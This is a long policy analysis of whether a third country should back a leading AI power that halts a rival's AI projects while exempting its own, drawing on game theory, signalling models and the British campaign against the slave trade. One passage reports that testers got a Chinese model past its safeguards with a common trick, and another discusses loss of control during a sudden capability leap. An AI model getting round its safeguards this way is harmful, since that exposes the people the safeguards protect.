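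The deal would give each state the means to destroy some of the other's computing power. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes two ways to do this. New data centres could contain shutdown switches that the rival controls. Or each state could build its new data centres in a third country, such as Mongolia for the Americans and Canada for the Chinese, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

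Kokotajlo reasons that the world's stock of chips would keep growing during a slowdown, so if the deal then collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Destroying whatever the two states had built since the deal would return them roughly to where they started.

Returning both states to their starting chip counts would favor L, however. Suppose L has 5 million chips and R has 1 million when the deal begins, and each adds 10 million. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed anything, L would have 15 million chips and R 11 million, so L would have about 1.4 times as many. If each destroyed the other's new chips, L would again have five times as many. Both states would lose by breaking the deal, but R would lose more. T should therefore ask whether the switches also cover chips that L already owns.

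Plan A would also require laboratories to publish the research done in their frontier training centres, while customers' use of AI would stay private. Publication would make it harder for L to keep a hidden lead in algorithms while appearing to comply, but it would also give those algorithms to anyone running a secret project. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the Plan A project accepts that algorithms will spread and relies on chips being much harder to hide. The plan therefore limits progress in algorithms and lets computing power grow. Another researcher, Tom Davidson, objects that the extra chips are "dry tinder", because a state could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the rules broke down.

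The project thinks that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. It also estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total to a secret project if it began a year before the deal and the United States enforced the rules competently. The middle estimate, before allowing for later detection, is equal to 1.5 million H100s, which would be enough to repeat the invented L's largest run in about eight days. This estimate is for the follower, and T needs the same one for the leader. L might be able to hide more, because it has more chips and knows before anyone else when it will propose a halt.

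A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan explains in detail how each side could destroy the other's computers but has no procedure for making decisions. This is a weakness because destroying computers is a crude way to settle most disputes. If L exceeded the limit by 10% and called it a mistake, R would have to overlook the breach or start a fight in which both would lose their new data centres.

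Scher and colleagues mention similar devices, including chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences, but leave them out of their treaty text. In the worked case, L has offered no such device. It can disrupt R's data centres, but nobody has an agreed way to disrupt L's. T could propose to host some of L's new chips, so that T could cut off their power if L broke its commitments. L might retaliate, but for the first time it would have something to lose in T.

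### A refusal clause that others could copy

L's legislature can weaken even a promise to admit inspectors when it turns that promise into law. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for all its members and lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. Scher notes that the inspected state has no right to refuse. Yet the 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The same law makes American companies obey the convention, which is why Scher and colleagues cite the law as a model for regulating AI companies.

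An exemption like this clause could spread without anyone amending a treaty. Every government has national security interests, so another member that wanted to keep inspectors out of a factory could pass the same clause and point to the American one. The United States would then find it awkward to object. The damage is hard to measure because no member has yet requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to refuse one.

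L could do the same after T has closed its ports to R's cargo. Before it commits, T should ask to see L's implementing law as well as the agreement. It can also ask L whether R may pass an identical law. If L would treat that as a breach of the halt, L's own law is an exemption.

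## Reasons a safety-minded leader might give for exempting itself

The leading power may have good reasons for exempting its own AI projects from the halts it enforces. Many countries let the police carry weapons that they forbid to everyone else, because somebody has to stop armed criminals, and the leading power could defend its projects in the same way. It could add that its lead gives it time to make AI safe, and that its laboratories are more careful than its rival's.

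### A lead as time to be careful

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that a large lead gives a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research and perhaps to go from roughly human ability to well beyond it within months. During those months, developers might have to stop for half a year to make sure they could still control their systems, or move much of their computing power from making models stronger to making them safe. A country two years ahead could "cash in" parts of its lead this way, in Aschenbrenner's phrase, and stay in front, but one only two months ahead would be too afraid of its rival to slow down.

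Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would fail. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated by building some more would have gained little. If a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, cheating could win the race, and each side would expect the other to try it. He would have the United States pull ahead first and, once it was clearly going to win, offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits. L's policy resembles this, except that L has moved to stop R while only six months ahead.

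Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out a similar view. The company believes the United States and its allies could lock in a 12-to-24-month lead by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from using American models' outputs to copy their abilities. It warns that in a close race, companies on both sides would release models before testing them properly, and governments would delay regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but expects them to go best while the United States is far ahead. It also fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most advanced AI for repression on a scale that human enforcers could not manage.

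Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against copying, and support for exports of American AI. None of these would limit American developers, though a month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for mandatory testing at home and a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic would also profit from all three. As with L, this conflict of interest is only a reason for readers to check the argument for themselves.

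The argument requires the leader to be far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken. The American lead is probably nearer six to nine months than two years, and Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). A leader with so small a margin would have to widen it before slowing down, and holding a rival back is one way to do that.

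### Careful builders and capable enforcers

L could also argue that the world is safer if its laboratories reach the most dangerous systems first. Anthropic reports that only three of China's 13 top laboratories had published any safety test results by last year. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. Chinese companies also often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove any safeguards.

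These differences are serious, but they mostly concern misuse. A laboratory can train a model to refuse questions about weapons and still not know whether the model will pursue goals of its own. T would need separate evidence that L can keep control of what it builds. Even with that evidence, if R's project were four times as dangerous as L's, that would justify stopping R first, but not letting L continue.

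The argument that L needs powerful AI to enforce the halt is harder to dismiss. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, is so good at finding flaws in software that the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in the whole of 2025. L could use such a model to protect its networks against retaliation, and perhaps to find a data centre that R had hidden. An enforcer whose AI was weaker than the violator's might fail at both. But the flaws such a model finds can be exploited as well as repaired. One Chinese analyst compared Mythos Preview to a Gatling gun facing an army that was still sharpening its swords, and R will see L's defensive tools in much the same way.

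### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments are rational and know this. It argues that if both hold, a race is likely to bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy in the winning state.

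Katzke and Futerman, like Mueller, think that a government that fears being disarmed may attack first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. They see three ways a leader could avoid such an attack, and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not understand what was coming, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might keep its project secret, but the data centres would be too large to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they hoped to win the race themselves, which they would hope for only if the leader's lead was too small for it to be cautious. L's halt on R removes that hope. If R believes that L will go on training while R cannot, R's remaining choices are to submit, to steal L's models or to attack.

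Loss of control also becomes more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in AI. Slower improvement would give other states time to keep up. A sudden leap would leave developers little time to adapt their methods of control to a far more powerful system. Aschenbrenner agrees that this period would be dangerous, and wants a long lead so that the leader can slow down during it. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore weaker against a leader that actually uses its lead for safety than against one that races.

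The third danger they identify is inside the leading state. If a system could defeat foreign armies, whoever controlled it would also have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country. That could be a company, a project's director or part of the security services. L's democracy would then depend on the goodwill of a few people, so the fact that L is a democracy gives T less assurance that its interests are safe.

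Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. Their numerical example, read the way their argument requires, gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. A state then does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine, so even very imperfect inspection could be good enough.

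The result depends on governments fearing a race as much as Katzke and Futerman think they should. If L's leaders believed they could win safely, they might value winning alone at 12 points instead of two, and would then prefer to race even if they were sure R would not. If Fearon is right to doubt that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, R has less reason to attack, but L also has less reason to insist on being first. China may not be in the race that L fears. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence.

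### Whether the argument survives the halt

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both describe a leader whose rival is still advancing. In the worked case, L is halting its rival, which undercuts L's best reason for continuing its own development.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that developing superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. American leaders consider all of these outcomes equally bad, so they would go ahead. But if a halt on China reduces the 20% to 2%, the American project becomes the larger danger, and by the same reasoning the United States should stop too.

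L can reply that no halt catches everything. R may have a hidden project that might eventually overtake L if L stopped completely. This is a fair point, but a project that runs on a few thousand hidden chips moves slowly, and L could stay ahead of it without training at full speed. L also cannot tell T that the halt works well enough to deserve T's support but too badly for L to slow down.

The danger also does not depend on the builder's nationality. L's scientists may be more careful than R's, and that care may reduce the risk a good deal. But if the halt is based on the claim that nobody yet knows how to build such systems safely, it should apply to L until L can show that it has learned how.

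### How long L could afford to stop

L may still fear that it would lose the lead at once if it stopped. The economist Li Gan models this mathematically in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, or more as its computing power grows. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower catches up.

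A simplified version of Gan's model, without growth in computing power, shows how this works. Say that the gap is 100 points and that R, six months behind, has been gaining 16.7 points a month, 13.3 by diffusion and 3.4 by its own research. If L stops and R keeps up that speed, R will draw level in six months. But diffusion brings in less each month, because there is less left to learn from L. After six months R is still 31 points behind, and it needs about six more to close the rest. In general, if *a* is the monthly gain from R's own research, *δ* the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *G* the gap when L stops, R catches up after

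ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

A leader with a six-month lead could therefore stop alone for about 12 months before R caught up. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and worked backwards to find how much of R's progress must come from diffusion for it to be true, which is about 81% at the start. If R relied entirely on its own research, it would catch up in six months or less. ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without American models to learn from suggests that diffusion matters in practice, but nobody has measured it precisely.

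L could also lengthen the time without interfering with R's laboratories. If L halved diffusion, for example by guarding its research better, the time would increase from 12 months to about 15.

Gan also estimates the chance of catastrophe in the period between the arrival of AI that can do the engineering work of AI research and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The table adds his figures for a leader with no rival, which apply if a halt stops R completely before its models become dangerous.

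| What the two states do | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger from the other | Chance if each continues until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| L alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and work on safety, then resume | 7% | 79% |
| R stays halted, L goes at full speed | 75% | 75% |
| R stays halted, L goes at its best steady pace | 6% | 6% |

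The calibration is illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts, and the comparisons between them are more useful. The 75% is another figure from the AI Futures Project, and Gan also tries 25%. In the first column, stopping R while L continues at full speed hardly reduces the danger. It helps more in the second column, where it does slightly better than a two-year joint pause because R resumes after that pause with weaker safety work than L's. L could fairly cite this result. But L does far better in both columns if it uses R's absence to slow down, putting only 0.06% of its computing power into making models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. By the model's formula, the whole period would then take L nearly six years, and T would have to live with L as the only state at the frontier throughout.

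The low figures in the first column also hold only if the first state to finish can end the danger from the other. Gan suggests a "defensive intervention" as one way this might happen. A leader that could do that would also be able to dominate T, so the safety that L's lead provides in this column could come with the power that T has reason to fear.

In Gan's model, some rules that make a leader's own project safer make the world less safe if the follower is still racing, which gives L another argument for exempting itself. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from L's project from 75% to 65%, but raises the total in the first column from 80% to 97%, because it slows L late on, when R can catch up and also have very powerful systems. L is right to worry about restraint that R doesn't share, but has much less reason to worry once R has stopped.

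### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If L and R both stopped, neither would lose ground, but Gan finds that their agreement would weaken with time. He assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause, because both states keep building data centres for other uses. A state that cheated later would therefore have more chips to use. If R began a secret project on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch L. If it began after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the visible gap between them would be the same. L would have to find the project and restart its own within that time.

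Gan then assigns values to the possible outcomes. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each government before it pays for inspection, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile if inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching it in time, because the cheater's expected payoff is then 68% of 3.2 plus 32% of 1.0, or roughly 2.5. As the available time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. Neither government will pay more than 1.5, the advantage of a pause over a race. In Gan's example, the cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when R could catch up in 6.9 months, and the voluntary agreement is no longer sustainable.

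Gan assumes the payoffs and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. Small changes to the assumptions greatly affect how long the agreement could last. If inspection cost half as much, it could last until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If inspection cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. The agreement could last only until month 12.4 if R's time to respond to cheating by L, which the main example holds at a year, also shrinks. Gan also treats successful cheating as more attractive than a joint pause, which Katzke and Futerman deny. If they are right, the agreement would be easier to keep.

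L might use this result to argue that a joint pause is bound to fail and that it should keep its exemption. But the problem comes from growing computing power and costly inspection, and L could address both by agreeing to limit new chips on both sides and paying for better inspection tools. It could also promise that both states would do the same safety research, which in Gan's example extends the agreement to month 25.5.

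### Different exemptions need different reasons

L may want to continue developing frontier models, keep its existing models, or keep AI tools for defence and enforcement. An argument for one of these may not support the others, and T should watch for a switch between them. For example, L might defend a new training run by saying that its hospitals rely on AI, but the hospitals rely on models that already exist.

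New frontier training needs the strongest reason, because it adds danger. Gan separates the risk of using a model of known ability from the risk of training a stronger one whose properties are unknown. A pause ends the training risk at once, while the risk from using existing models continues but declines as researchers learn more. L would have to show that it needs a stronger model even though R has stopped. It might have evidence of a hidden project, or it might need to run a safety experiment that only a stronger model allows. Either reason would justify only a particular run of a stated size, with inspectors present.

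The leader can more easily justify keeping its existing models because its hospitals rely on them, but that reason covers only ordinary use, not research on successor models. R's hospitals rely on AI too, so R should be able to keep its models on the same terms.

Enforcement tools need to be better than anything a violator could use against them. L's models are already ahead of R's, so L does not need a new one for enforcement until a hidden project threatens to catch up. L could limit the tools to a few agencies and named tasks, and let an outside auditor check the records of their use. It will want to hide some of its methods, but it can reveal which agencies have access and how much computing power they use.

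### Questions for L

T should ask what L will do with the time it gains. In Gan's model, a leader that stops for 12 months and turns its research computing to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If it gives all its computing power to paying customers instead, the chance is still 71%. L should therefore be able to state what share of its computing power goes to safety research now and will go there during the halt, not just promise to take safety seriously. L could also spend some of the time making a fairer halt possible. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends extending the American lead to gain time, but it also recommends prototypes of inspection technology and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

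T can also ask how large a lead L needs. Anthropic at least gives a figure, 12 to 24 months. But in the future it hopes for, the United States has that lead by 2028 and is still extending it, and the paper gives no point at which American companies would slow down. If L gives T a figure, T can ask for the terms to state what L's laboratories will stop doing once they reach that lead.

T can test whether an exemption is larger than its purpose requires by proposing a smaller one. If L wants to keep training to guard against a hidden project, T could propose that L train only after showing evidence of one, and only up to the level that project could have reached. If L objects that a large run takes months to prepare, T could let it prepare but not begin. If L rejects every narrower exemption without explaining what each would fail to do, L probably has a purpose beyond the stated one.

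Finally, if L says it is exempt because its laboratories are careful, T can ask it to publish the standard of care they meet and to let any laboratory that meets it, including one in R, resume work. L could reasonably worry that R might pass the tests and then drop its precautions, but inspectors could keep checking there, as they would in L. If L would still keep R's laboratory closed, the exemption depends on something other than care.

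## What the enforcer's self-restraint proves about its motive

L may answer T's questions by giving something up, for example by canceling a training run or letting foreign inspectors count its chips. T would then have evidence beyond L's word. How much T could infer about L's motive would depend on how much a leader that wanted dominance would have lost by taking the same step.

### Why promises carry little information

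Suppose L's president promises that L wants safety for everyone and no advantage for itself. A president who wanted dominance would make the same promise as one who meant it, since both need T to close its ports to R's cargo. T can measure how informative an observation is by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. The promise is about equally probable either way, so its ratio is close to one and it should hardly change T's opinion. Signing a treaty that nobody enforces is not much more informative, because a leader that plans to ignore it can sign as easily as one that plans to obey it.

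Statements are more informative when they are risky to make. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threat can damage relations well beyond the immediate dispute, which gives a less determined state a reason not to make one. L's open threat to disrupt R's data centres is therefore fairly good evidence that L is determined to stop R. T learns little from the threat about L's motive, since a leader seeking safety and one seeking dominance could be equally determined. T would learn more about it if L announced that its own newest model had failed a safety test, because a leader seeking dominance would want to keep that quiet.

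### What makes an action informative

The standard account of when actions reveal hidden qualities comes from economics. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence imagines an employer who cannot tell which applicants are productive. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* in money and effort, and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to everyone who reaches a required level, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

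Education then raises an applicant's pay by 1. The less productive applicants won't get the education if *y\** is more than 1. The more productive ones will if *y\**/2 is less than 1, so *y\** must be less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. This works because education costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

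A costly signal from L works in the same way. Let *B* be the outside support that L gains if it binds itself to the limit. Let *c_S* be the cost of doing so for a leader that seeks safety, and *c_H* the cost for a leader that seeks dominance. Each kind of leader binds itself if the support is worth more than the cost, so restraint reveals the motive when

*c_S* < *B* < *c_H*.

These are net costs, so *c_S* is smaller for a leader that fears its own laboratories' work, because stopping that work brings some relief. A leader that wants dominance gives up what it values most. The table gives three cases, with invented numbers on an arbitrary scale.

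| Case | *B* | *c_S* | *c_H* | L seeking safety | L seeking dominance | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is cheap for a sincere leader | 10 | 4 | 25 | Binds itself and gains 6 | Refuses, as it would lose 15 | The motive |
| A sincere leader thinks its lead keeps everyone safe | 10 | 14 | 25 | Refuses, as it would lose 4 | Refuses, as it would lose 15 | Nothing |
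| Outsiders offer a large reward | 30 | 4 | 25 | Binds itself and gains 26 | Binds itself and gains 5 | Nothing |

In the second case, T would be wrong to treat L's exemption as proof of ambition. T could instead look for a restraint that a sincere leader could accept without losing its lead. Suppose opening its largest sites to inspectors would reduce L's payoff by 3 if it sought safety and by 12 if it sought dominance, because only a leader seeking dominance has plans to hide. With *B* at 10, L's decision would again reveal its motive.

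The third case is awkward for T because a more generous offer makes L's restraint less informative. The result would be the same if *c_S* were 14. Even so, if a reward of 30 gets L to stop training dangerous models, T is safer whatever L's motive is. But T can't assume that L would still hold back if it no longer needed the reward.

*B* includes only the support that L would lose by refusing. If T has already promised to back the halt, T's support adds nothing to *B*, and even a sincere leader who would lose only 4 by restraint has no reason to bind itself. T might then mistake the exemption for a sign of ambition, even though T's own promise caused it. T should therefore tell L, before L decides, that its support depends on L's answer.

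T cannot observe any of these numbers. Spence's employer hires many people, learns how productive they are and corrects its beliefs, whereas T may see only one halt. T can still estimate *c_H* by asking what an ambitious leader would have done with whatever L gave up. Such a leader would lose almost nothing by closing an obsolete data centre, but a great deal by cancelling the run meant to produce L's next military model.

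### Four ways for L to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually because their own public would punish them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more. Installment costs are future costs that a state will bear whatever happens, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs are costs that a state bears at once but can recover by keeping its word. The examples in the table apply these categories to L.

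| Kind of cost | When L pays | Whether L can avoid or recover the cost by keeping its word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | L scraps a half-finished training run |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | L's leaders promise their voters to obey the limit |
| Installment | Later | No | L pays for foreign inspectors every year |
| Reducible | At once | Yes | L leaves a deposit abroad and gets it back if it obeys |

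Wasting money would be a poor signal, because it would cost an ambitious leader no more than any other. Scrapping a training run is better if an ambitious leader would miss the model more. A deposit costs more to a leader that plans to cheat, since only a leader that plans to obey expects to get it back. A deposit is a reducible cost, and in Quek's experiments reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. The other three kinds of cost did so only when they were high. Even so, a government that expected to dominate the world economy might write off a few billion dollars. It would find a deposit of advanced chips harder to give up.

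Accepting inspection can both send a costly signal and create a commitment. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes these as two of the main ways institutions might influence states. L would bear the intrusion now, which is a signal, and would be more likely to get caught if it later broke the limit, which strengthens its commitment. T would benefit from the commitment even if both kinds of leader would have accepted the inspectors.

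### Reassuring a rival

T only observes L, but R has to decide whether to trust L while L is threatening R's laboratories. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that costly signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd has also argued that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev won American cooperation only when he sent such signals, for example by withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe.

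*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes Kydd's model, in which two players meet twice and each time choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1, and the other gets 1 if benign or 2 if hostile. If neither cooperates, both get 0. First-round payoffs are multiplied by *α*, which sets how much is at stake before the players know each other.

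Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. A hostile player who pretends to be friendly in the first round gives up *α*, whatever the other does, for a one-in-three chance of exploiting a trusting partner in the second. That chance is worth two-thirds of a point, so pretending isn't worthwhile if *α* is above two-thirds. A benign player who cooperates in the first round gains *α* if the other is benign and loses *α* if not, so it expects to lose a third of *α*. In return, it gets a one-in-three chance of mutual cooperation later, which is also worth two-thirds of a point, so cooperating is worthwhile if *α* is below 2. If *α* is between two-thirds and 2, only benign players cooperate in the first round, and each player learns whether the other is benign.

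Kydd concludes that a suitable range exists no matter how little the players trust each other. For L, this suggests a first step that is neither trivial nor ruinous, such as suspending one large training run for a few months while R's inspectors watch.

People find this harder than the model implies. Yoder and Haynes had 321 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, play the game for small sums of money. As predicted, cooperation was more informative when more was at stake. Benign players accounted for less than 60% of the friendly opening moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But they also became less willing to risk cooperating as the stakes rose. When initial trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the second round 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Governments may behave differently from students playing for a dollar, but they have more to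 lose, and L and R would begin with very little trust.

Brandon Yoder has since argued, in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), that reassuring a rival is systematically harder than convincing it that one is willing to fight. Yoder gives three reasons, and all of them apply to L.

The most serious concern for T is that a state whose power is growing may cooperate only because others can still constrain it. L needs T's help to make the halt work. Two years into a successful halt, L might need that help much less, so its good behaviour at the start is weak evidence of what it will do then. L's restraint would be more reassuring if L could not easily reverse it, or if it lasted after L stopped needing T.

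Honest states may also avoid reassuring others because the available signals would make them vulnerable, as in the model's second case. And outsiders may not know the reason for a friendly act. L might suspend a training run because it was short of electricity, or because its engineers had found a better method. Before giving L credit for restraint, T should check whether L had another reason to stop.

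Outsiders can be biased too. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment in which Americans took other states' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but doubted the credibility of conciliatory ones. If T's officials think the same way, they will give too much weight to L's exemption and too little to any later concession. Writing down in advance what would change their minds, and by how much, would help them avoid this.

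### Putting numbers on a belief

T's officials can combine several observations by stating their belief as odds and multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. The example below uses invented probabilities and leaves out mixed motives for simplicity. Suppose T starts with even odds that L is mainly seeking safety.

T then learns that L has exempted its own laboratories. T thinks a leader seeking safety would do this with probability 0.6, since some sincere leaders see their lead as a protection. It thinks a leader seeking dominance would do it with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63, so the odds that L seeks safety fall from 1 to 0.63. The probability falls from 50% to about 39%, which should make T slightly more suspicious.

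Next, L agrees to let outsiders inspect its largest sites. T thinks a safety-seeking leader that had exempted itself would agree to this with probability 0.4, and a dominance-seeking one with probability 0.05. The ratio is 8, so the odds that L seeks safety rise to about 5.05, a probability of about 83%. L is still exempt, but its agreement to inspections more than offsets the evidence from the exemption because a dominance-seeking leader would rarely agree to them.

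| What changes | Probability of safety after the exemption | After inspection as well |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 39% | 83% |
| A safety-seeking leader exempts itself with probability 0.9 | 49% | 88% |
| A dominance-seeking leader accepts inspection with probability 0.2 | 39% | 56% |
| T begins with a 20% probability of safety | 14% | 56% |
| T begins with an 80% probability of safety | 72% | 95% |

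The result depends heavily on the 0.05 probability that an ambitious leader would accept inspectors. If inspectors could see only the sites that L had declared, and L could do secret work elsewhere, such a leader would have less to fear from them and be more likely to accept them. Raising the probability to 0.2 removes most of the reassurance. T should therefore establish what inspectors could find before it decides how much L's acceptance of them should reassure it.

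An official's conclusion also depends on their starting belief. Officials who start at 20% and 80% will still disagree after seeing the same evidence, though less than before. But they can find out whether they disagree about L's past or about what an inspection would prove.

T can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose that after accepting inspectors, L publishes the number of chips at each site and invites journalists to visit. If T gave each of these steps a ratio of 8, its confidence in L would rise to 99.7%. But once inspectors are going to count the chips anyway, either kind of leader gives up very little by publishing the figures, so the extra steps deserve a ratio close to one. T should ask how probable each new observation is given everything it already knows. The same caution applies to evidence against L. If L exempts its military laboratories, classified data centres and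 defence contractors, all three exemptions may follow from one decision to keep the armed forces out of the halt.

Even if the 83% is well founded, it is only a probability about L's motive. T would still have to estimate *h*, the probability that a successful halt would leave L able to dominate T, and *h* could be high even if L is sincere.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, at great expense to Britain, and for the next 60 years British governments persuaded, paid and forced other states, including rivals, to end theirs. British ships had carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies, which depended on slave labour, produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Britain had also destroyed French and Spanish naval power at Trafalgar in 1805.

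Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mostly to disease, and an average of 1.78% of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national product from 1975 to 1996.

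Very little of this cost came from policing other countries. The navy, the courts and the diplomacy cost 0.05% of national income. Britain lost much more by giving up the slave trade and the business of supplying slave traders (0.55%) and through lower exports to the British West Indies (0.54%). Britons also paid more for sugar (0.24%). The separate items add up to slightly more than the stated total, perhaps because two of them overlap, but their relative sizes are clear. British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after the ban, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

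If Britain had only wanted an excuse to board foreign ships, it might well have paid 0.05% of its income for one, but it would have had no need to damage its own sugar industry. Similarly, T should give L little credit for what it spends on enforcement, because a leader seeking dominance would gladly spend the same. L's sacrifices at home are better evidence of its motive.

Historical research supports the view that the British were mostly sincere. Kaufmann and Pape find no noticeable material benefit to Britain, and note that its new naval bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the valuable sea routes. Some members of Parliament tried to end the patrols because of the cost. Gwee and Tan studied the votes and found that ideology was the main factor behind support for the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

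After Britain gave up the slave trade, it had a commercial reason to stop competitors from taking it over. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that this explains much. By the late 1830s, when Britain began to press other states hard, almost no one stood to gain except West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence. Most other Britons would have faced higher prices.

The campaign's supporters sincerely opposed slavery, but their concern for humanity was not impartial. The core supporters were Protestants outside the established Church, who believed that God would punish England for its sins and saw slavery as one part of a corrupt order at home. Kaufmann and Pape describe these Protestants' programme as closer to cultural imperialism than to selfless concern for others. Their votes often decided which of the two main parties governed, so governments found it safer to continue the campaign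 than to drop it. In Fearon's terms, those votes tied the government's hands. T could ask who in L would punish its leaders for abandoning their own limits, and whether those people could bring down a government.

### Why the sacrifice did not settle the suspicion

Foreigners could learn very little about Britain's motives from its early enforcement of the slave trade ban, because until 1814 Britain was at war with almost every slave-trading nation and would have attacked their ships anyway. Governments can also hide a moral motive behind a selfish one, as well as the reverse. In 1806, ministers presented an earlier, partial ban as a way to weaken French colonies. When an opponent accused Lord Grenville, the prime minister, of using the national interest to disguise abolition, he replied that he would be glad "not of the disguise, but of the abolition".

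Britain needed other countries' permission to search their ships in peacetime, and without it a slaver could escape by flying a foreign flag. French and American observers suspected that Britain really wanted more control over the seas. Americans had particular reason to worry, since the Royal Navy had stopped their ships before the War of 1812 and forced sailors into its service. In 1822 the British minister in Washington asked John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, whether he could imagine a greater evil than the slave trade. Adams wrote in his diary that he said yes, because letting foreign officers search American ships in peacetime would be "making slaves of ourselves".

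Adams objected to the searches themselves, whatever Britain's motive, so Britain's sacrifices did not answer his objection. The objection was also convenient for slave traders. The United States had banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing to stop slavers from using its flag until 1862. R's complaints could likewise rest on a sound principle and still protect bad conduct.

Britain tried to meet such objections by offering equal terms. It proposed treaties that would let each country's warships search the other's merchant ships. Courts of Mixed Commission, with officials from both countries, would try the seized ships and crews, so Britain would not be the only judge in its own case. But the courts had no authority over countries that had not agreed to them, and slavers switched to those countries' flags.

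The right of search was formally equal, but Britain supplied nearly all the patrols. France accepted mutual search in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger that Britain had to agree to suspend the arrangement in 1845. That year an MP, William Hutt, asked the House of Commons how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships had chased, burnt or sunk British smuggling vessels.

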